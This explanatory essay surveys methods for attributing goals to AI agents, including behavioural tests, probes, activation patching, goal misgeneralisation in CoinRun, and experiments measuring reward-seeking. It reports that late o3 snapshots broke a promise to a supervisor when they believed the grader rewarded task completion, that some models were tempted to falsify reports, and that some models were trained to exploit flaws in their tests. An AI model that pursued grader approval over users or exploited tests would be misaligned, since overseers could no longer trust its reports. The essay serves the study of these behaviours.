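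This doesn't conflict with the proof by Richens and colleagues that we can extract a world model from a capable agent's choices, because the observer in that proof can give the agent any goal and watch what it does. Someone who only has a record of an agent pursuing its usual goal can't do that.

### Changing what the agent believes

An observer can also intervene on what an agent believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. We can test this by seeing what it does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, that suggests a habit, because a dog trying to change the owner's mind would have a reason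 to try something else.

The same method helps with the corridor robot. Before it leaves cell 2, we can tell it where its charger is, sometimes giving the wrong location. We assume it believes us and has one of three goals: to reach its charger, to be in cell 5, or to get as far from its charger as possible.

| What the robot wants | Told "the charger is in cell 1" | Told "the charger is in cell 5" |
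|---|---|---|
| To be at its charger | Goes left | Goes right |
| To be in cell 5 | Goes right | Goes right |
| To be far from its charger | Goes right | Goes left |

All three goals could explain the original walk to cell 5, but each gives a different row. We could distinguish them just by controlling the robot's belief, without moving the charger or looking inside the robot, because we could then no longer explain away a surprising result by supposing that the robot believed something else.

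Attributing goals from behaviour is more difficult with language models. Smith and colleagues recommend putting a model in closely related situations that differ in what it has reason to believe, and measuring how its actions change. But a prompt can invite role-play as well as supply facts. If a prompt describes a fictional company and the model then makes a false statement, the model may be lying, may have come to believe the statement, or may be playing a part in a story. The observer has to check what the model believes in the new situation before drawing conclusions about its goals.

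The robot might also believe the opposite of everything we tell it and want to get away from its charger. It would then go left when we say "cell 1" and right when we say "cell 5", exactly like a robot that trusts us and wants to charge. We can tell the two apart by putting the charger where we said it was and letting the robot arrive. A robot that trusts us will plug itself in, while the other will see the charger and walk away.

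If a robot plugs itself into its charger, we could still suppose that it wants to avoid the charger and doesn't believe its own sensors. McGregor and colleagues allow the observer to know how a system would respond to every possible input, and many combinations of beliefs and goals still fit its behaviour. But we would have to give this robot another false belief for each new test, whereas "it wants its charger" predicted all the results in advance.

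## Looking for goals inside trained networks

A robot that goes to its charger in every test we can think of may still have no part that represents the charger as its desired location. To find out, we have to look inside it. The corridor robot was easy to inspect because its memory held two readable numbers. A trained neural network is harder to inspect because it produces long lists of unlabelled numbers, called activations, as it processes an input.

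Researchers mostly use two methods. The first is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact, such as where the charger is, from the network's activations. If the probe works on new inputs, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by changing some activations while the network is running and checking whether its behaviour changes.

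Researchers who look for goals inside a trained network might find a world model, a target or a comparison between the two. Or they might find only a plan, meaning the actions the network is about to take. A plan is easy to mistake for a goal, but the same plan can serve different goals. "Right, right, right" could be a plan for reaching the charger or for being in cell 5.

Looking for goals in a network's weights, the numbers fixed during training, has worked less well. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and their classifiers did no better than chance at identifying a network's task from its weights. Many different sets of weights can perform the same task, so it helps to observe a network while it runs.

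### A language model on a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal, Fade Chen and colleagues tested how GPT-OSS-20B, a language model whose weights OpenAI has published, moves through square grids. The prompt showed the whole grid as text, with A for the agent, G for the goal and # for walls, and told the model to get from A to G in as few steps as possible. The grids measured from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and varied from open rooms to mazes. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on those with more walls, but rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference.

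The researchers then took activations from a middle layer of the network, at the end of the prompt and before the model began to reason. They trained a probe to use these activations and a cell's coordinates to predict whether the cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. It was right about roughly 70 per cent of cells, and 75.7 per cent on 11-by-11 grids. A simpler linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations, was right about 39.1 per cent on the same grids. The first probe often missed walls, but its best predictions of where the agent and the goal were had an average error of less than two cells, even on the largest grids.

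So the network has a rough map, which is part of a world model. G's position is also part of the map, since a network that had to stay as far from G as possible would need to represent it too.

If the model acts on this map, errors in the map should explain some of its wrong moves. Arghal and colleagues compared the model's moves with the best moves on each decoded map. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 82.5 per cent of its moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were right on the decoded map, much as walking to cell 5 was right on the corridor robot's outdated map. This share was 88.4 per cent on grids with few walls and 37.4 per cent in mazes, where a map that leaves out walls is least useful. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial fraction of the failures came from poor maps rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

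I think the evidence is weaker than the 57.9 per cent suggests. The real grid predicts the model's moves better than the decoded map does. On the real grid, 86.9 per cent of moves were optimal. Going by the published averages, about 13 moves in 100 were right only on the real grid, and about 8 were right only on the decoded map, so the probe evidently missed information that the model had. An inaccurate map will also make some wrong moves look right by chance, because two of the four directions are often equally good in an open grid. To find out how much of the 57.9 per cent is due to chance, we would need the same figure for maps with random errors of a similar size.

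When the researchers considered several likely positions for the agent and the goal instead of one, the decoded maps fitted more of the agent's moves than the real grid did. But if a move counts as correct when it fits any of the candidate positions, adding candidates can raise the score and never lower it.

They also looked for something like a comparison. Another probe estimated how many steps the agent was from the goal, which is the gap itself if measured as a distance. It was off by about three steps on average and accounted for less than half of the variation. Some of the variation it did account for could come from grid size alone, because larger grids have longer routes.

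There was better evidence of a short plan. A probe that predicted the model's next ten moves all at once got the first one right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Before reasoning, the probe got the first five moves all right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Guesses that took into account that agents often take several steps in the same direction would beat that 0.1 per cent. The map became harder to read after reasoning, with accuracy falling from about 75 to 60 per cent. The model may keep less of the map in an easily readable form once it has chosen a move.

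### Swapping one grid for another

To test whether the model uses the map, Arghal and colleagues made pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal and had no optimal move in common. They ran the model on one grid and replaced some of its activations with those from the other, a method called activation patching. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but patching every layer at once did when applied at the text of the grid or just before the answer.

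The second result is less informative than it sounds, because replacing everything the model has computed about the grid more or less gives it the other grid, and replacing everything just before the answer gives it the other answer. The researchers call these experiments preliminary and describe causal links as an open challenge. The map may be spread over many layers, so changing one layer leaves copies intact in others.

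For our purposes, the experiments also changed the wrong thing. Moving the goal square is like moving the robot's charger, because it changes where G is but not the target, "reach G". The prompt sets that target, and a different instruction would replace it, but we don't know whether the model turns the instruction into a separate target inside the network. To test this, one could mark two squares in the same grid, G and H, and change only which one the prompt names as the goal. The map should then stay the same, and whatever changes inside the network is a candidate for the target.

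Keys also influenced the model's moves, even when they were useless. In grids where a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time. It reached the goal 71.4 per cent of the time in these grids, compared with 75.5 per cent in the same grids without a key.

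Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also contribute, since it explains how keys work and stresses that the agent must pick one up before it can open a door. Deleting those sentences would be one way to check.

### Cheese, corners and boxes

Other researchers have studied networks that receive no instructions in a prompt, so any goal must have come from training. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network trained with rewards to find cheese in mazes. The researchers ran it on the same maze with and without cheese, then subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector from the network's activations as it ran, the network ignored the cheese.

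The researchers may have removed the network's information that there was any cheese, rather than its desire for cheese. A cheese vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its old position. This suggests that the vector changed the network's map of the maze, since a general desire for cheese shouldn't depend on where the cheese is. By editing activations that track the cheese, the researchers could also partly redirect the network to places where there wasn't any, which again looks like a change to its map.

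They made a second vector by opening a path to the top right-hand corner of a maze and comparing activations before and after. Adding this vector drew the network more strongly towards the corner, and it often worked in other mazes. The researchers suggest that the network stores how much priority to give the corner. During training, the cheese was always near there, so heading that way was rewarded. A stored priority would be closer to a target than the cheese vector is. But the corner lies in the same direction in every maze, so the vector might just make the network more likely to move up and right.

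Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The network had no built-in planner. The researchers used probes to find concepts that a planner would need and traced how plans formed in the activations. When they intervened on the plans, the network's behavior changed. The plans emerged during training alongside an ability to benefit from extra computation. Arghal and colleagues cite similar findings by Taufeeque and colleagues on a recurrent network that plays the same game.

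This is much better causal evidence than the patching on the grid, but it is evidence of a plan rather than a target. Bush and colleagues say that the network's method resembles a bidirectional search, which works forwards from the present situation and backwards from the desired one. A backward search needs a starting point, so something in the network presumably picks out the marked squares as places where boxes should end up. That could be a target we could change, or a fixed part of the procedure, like the float arm in a toilet tank. If a small edit made the network push boxes onto another kind of square, that would be good evidence of a target.

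*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) addresses the more general question of how goal-directed a policy is, whatever its goal. Xu and Rivera compare policies that are optimal for randomly chosen rewards with policies chosen at random, and also consider whether the rewards are sparse, meaning nonzero in only a few situations. A policy counts as more goal-directed if it looks optimized for a reward, especially a sparse one. They offer this as a general guideline rather than a strict formula. A probe based on it could detect goal-directedness without finding a world model or a target. It might also give a high score to a policy that simply runs to the right, since that policy is optimal if the only reward is at the right-hand end.

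### Running past the coin

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues found a network that behaved this way. They trained it on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as well as before. This is called goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for something other than what its designers rewarded.

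*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites CoinRun as a case of right outputs for the wrong reasons, along with a classifier that was supposed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took them.

Defining an agent's goal as its reward describes the CoinRun agent's training better than it describes the agent. Under that definition, the agent wants the coin but is surprisingly bad at getting it once it is moved. A utility function fitted to the training runs could put all its value on either the coin or the right-hand end of the level, so we need the runs with a moved coin to choose between them.

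Under the gap definition, we should also ask whether the agent compares its position with a target such as "be at the right-hand end" or just runs right from wherever it is. A level in which the only route to the end starts with a long detour to the left would help distinguish the two, as the key at the wrong end of the corridor did. An agent with a target and a decent map would take the detour, while one that had only learned to run right would get stuck. Dennett's intentional stance doesn't require knowing what happens inside the agent, but it would still favour whichever description correctly predicted whether the agent took the detour.

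The AI safety researcher Alex Turner gave a general argument in 2022 for expecting such cases. Reward acts on a network from outside, by strengthening whatever computations led to it. If running right led to the coin, training strengthened running right. The agent needn't represent the coin, let alone the reward. *Physics of RL*, an essay on how reward shapes what models think about, describes the extreme case in which a model just memorises good actions for every training environment, like the corridor robot with the table of moves.

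Turner argues that reward is a cause of an agent's goals but not automatically one of them. An agent could still come to represent its reward and aim at it. Whether an agent does this depends on the particular system, and researchers began to measure it in 2026.

### Models that side with their grader

Højmark and colleagues call a language model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves the same way as a model that cares about the developers' wishes.

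In the corridor, we separated goals like these by telling the robot where its charger was. Telling a language model what its grader likes works less well, because the model may not believe it or may recognise a test. In one of the researchers' examples, a model identified the stated preference as a trap and chose the other side.

They instead changed the models' beliefs through further training. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which, for example, OpenAI's grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described what the grader and the users liked but not how AI models behave, so that the model couldn't just imitate what it read.

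The conflict between grader and users matters because, in earlier trials that gave only one party's preference, the models reasoned that the others probably agreed. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a coding style, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style.

The measure compares how often the two copies use a feature, on a scale of log-odds:

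gap = log-odds(feature, if the grader wants it and the users don't) − log-odds(feature, if the users want it and the grader doesn't).

A positive gap means the model favours the grader. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. In three other kinds of task, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attributed this to weak training and the original model's preference for the grader.

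They then applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run for capabilities, without safety training. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. The gaps between the two sides in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership, changed comparatively little. Those gaps should have grown too if later snapshots were just better at absorbing documents. The increase in siding with the grader was clear in two of the four main kinds of task and mixed in the others.

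Coding style is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment on honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise, if the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise, if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

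In each column, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership had the opposite preference. The late snapshot broke its promise about as often before it read any documents, so the large gap comes mainly from how honest it became when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. In a second test, which tempted the models to falsify reports, the gap was again small for the early snapshot and large for the late one.

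A fixed ranking of honesty against finished tasks can't explain both of the late snapshot's figures. A ranking of outcomes by grader approval can explain both if we add the belief that the documents instilled. So the utility definition works once we choose the right kind of outcomes. The gap definition also describes the result naturally, since the researchers changed part of the model's world model and its behaviour changed as we would expect if it had a constant goal of pleasing the grader.

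Defining the goal as reward also works better here than it did for CoinRun. But the model acted on its belief about the grader, and would have done so even if no one was going to reward it.

The experiment doesn't show whether grader approval is the model's final goal. A model might also seek approval to protect some other goal from further training, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both cases. The two kinds of model would behave differently in situations where approval no longer helped with the other goal.

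Not every trained model behaves like this, either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after training with automatically checkable rewards. The effect didn't appear. That counts against the idea that such training always produces reward-seeking, although a smaller effect or a difference in the amount of training could also explain the result.

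A model that already exploits flaws in its tests should be an easier case. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to do this. For one coding feature, its average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The shift was only 15 points for a similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 for the original.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

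If a model can earn reward without thinking about reward, we need some reason why it would start. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats training as selection among patterns of thought. A pattern becomes more common if it leads to reward, and patterns that were common to begin with have an advantage.

*Physics of RL* adds that the variety of the training matters. Its toy model sorts attempts at a task into two kinds. In some, the model reasons about how to get reward, and in the rest it relies on skills that are specific to the task. If p is the share of reward-seeking attempts,

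average reward = p × (reward when reward-seeking) + (1 − p) × (reward when using task-specific skill).

Suppose a model reasons about reward in 1 per cent of attempts and succeeds in 60 per cent of those. In the rest, it uses a task-specific skill that succeeds 20 per cent of the time. Suppose also that training raises the log-odds of reward-seeking and of the skill succeeding in proportion to how much each increase would raise the average reward. The rate is then proportional to 0.01 × 0.99 × (0.6 − 0.2) ≈ 0.004 for reward-seeking and 0.99 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 0.16 for the skill. With a single task, the skill therefore improves about 40 times as fast. Its success rate reaches 60 per cent while reward-seeking is still rare, and reward-seeking then has no advantage.

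If the same amount of training is divided among 100 tasks and no skill carries over from one task to another, each skill gets a hundredth of the practice, so the push on it falls to 0.0016. Reasoning about reward is useful in all 100 tasks, so if it transfers fully, the push on it is still 0.004. It now grows faster than any of the skills and can become common before they catch up. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the tasks must be for this to happen. In the essay's simulations, this relationship was close to a straight line when both quantities were on logarithmic scales.

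The result depends heavily on the assumption that reward-seeking transfers better than other skills. Commenters on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well and has nothing to do with seeking reward, so variety should favour useful general skills too. Another commenter suggested that reward-seeking might depend on task-specific skill, since a model that has learned which tests the grader runs still has to write code that passes them. *Physics of RL* describes some of its assumptions as strong and unrealistic, and recommends testing them on small models before applying them to large ones.

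*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and other researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more general theory. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It too predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. The researchers tested the framework on several training setups.

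Varying the coin's position during training is the obvious remedy for the CoinRun agent's goal misgeneralisation, because running right is then no longer rewarded. The same approach can't remove a reward-seeker that predicts the grader correctly, because it scores as well as a model with the intended goal in every environment. Varied training may even make a reward-seeker more likely.

### What would count as finding a target

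Suppose the corridor robot is in cell 2, its charger is in cell 5 and there is a window in cell 1. An engineer edits the robot's activations, and it goes left instead of right. The edit could have changed its map, its target or just its plan. To tell which, we can watch what the robot does when it gets to cell 1. We can also swap the charger and the window, let the robot see the swap, and run it again from cell 2 with the same edit.

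| What the edit changed | On reaching cell 1 | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Map: "the charger is in cell 1" | Finds no charger and looks elsewhere | Goes left and plugs in |
| Target: the window instead of the charger | Stays by the window | Goes right, to the window |
| Plan: "go left" | Keeps pushing against the wall | Goes left, whatever is there |

After the swap, only the edited target sends the robot to the right. A convincing demonstration in a trained network would work the same way. Researchers would change part of the activations but not the weights. The network would then pursue a different goal as competently as it had pursued the old one, from many starting points and in environments that weren't used to find the edit. Probes should still read the same map as before. Otherwise, the edit may only have given the network a false map of its surroundings. Random edits of the same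 size shouldn't have this effect.

By this test, the cheese vector looks like an edit to a map, while Bush and colleagues intervened on plans. Patching every layer of GPT-OSS-20B changed too much at once for the test to give a clear result. Failing the test wouldn't prove that a network has no goal, since its target may be spread over so many activations that no small edit can isolate it. Researchers could still attribute a goal to the network from its behaviour.

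The late snapshot of o3 would be a good model to try this on. If researchers could find the representation of the grader as the one to please and substitute users for the grader, the snapshot should follow users' preferences in both copies. It should also still answer correctly when asked what the grader likes.

Anthropic ran a related experiment on its model Claude Fable 5. Højmark and colleagues report that steering against a representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is causal evidence that the model used the representation. But the lower reward doesn't show that the model stopped wanting to please its grader, because losing track of what the grader checks would also lower it.
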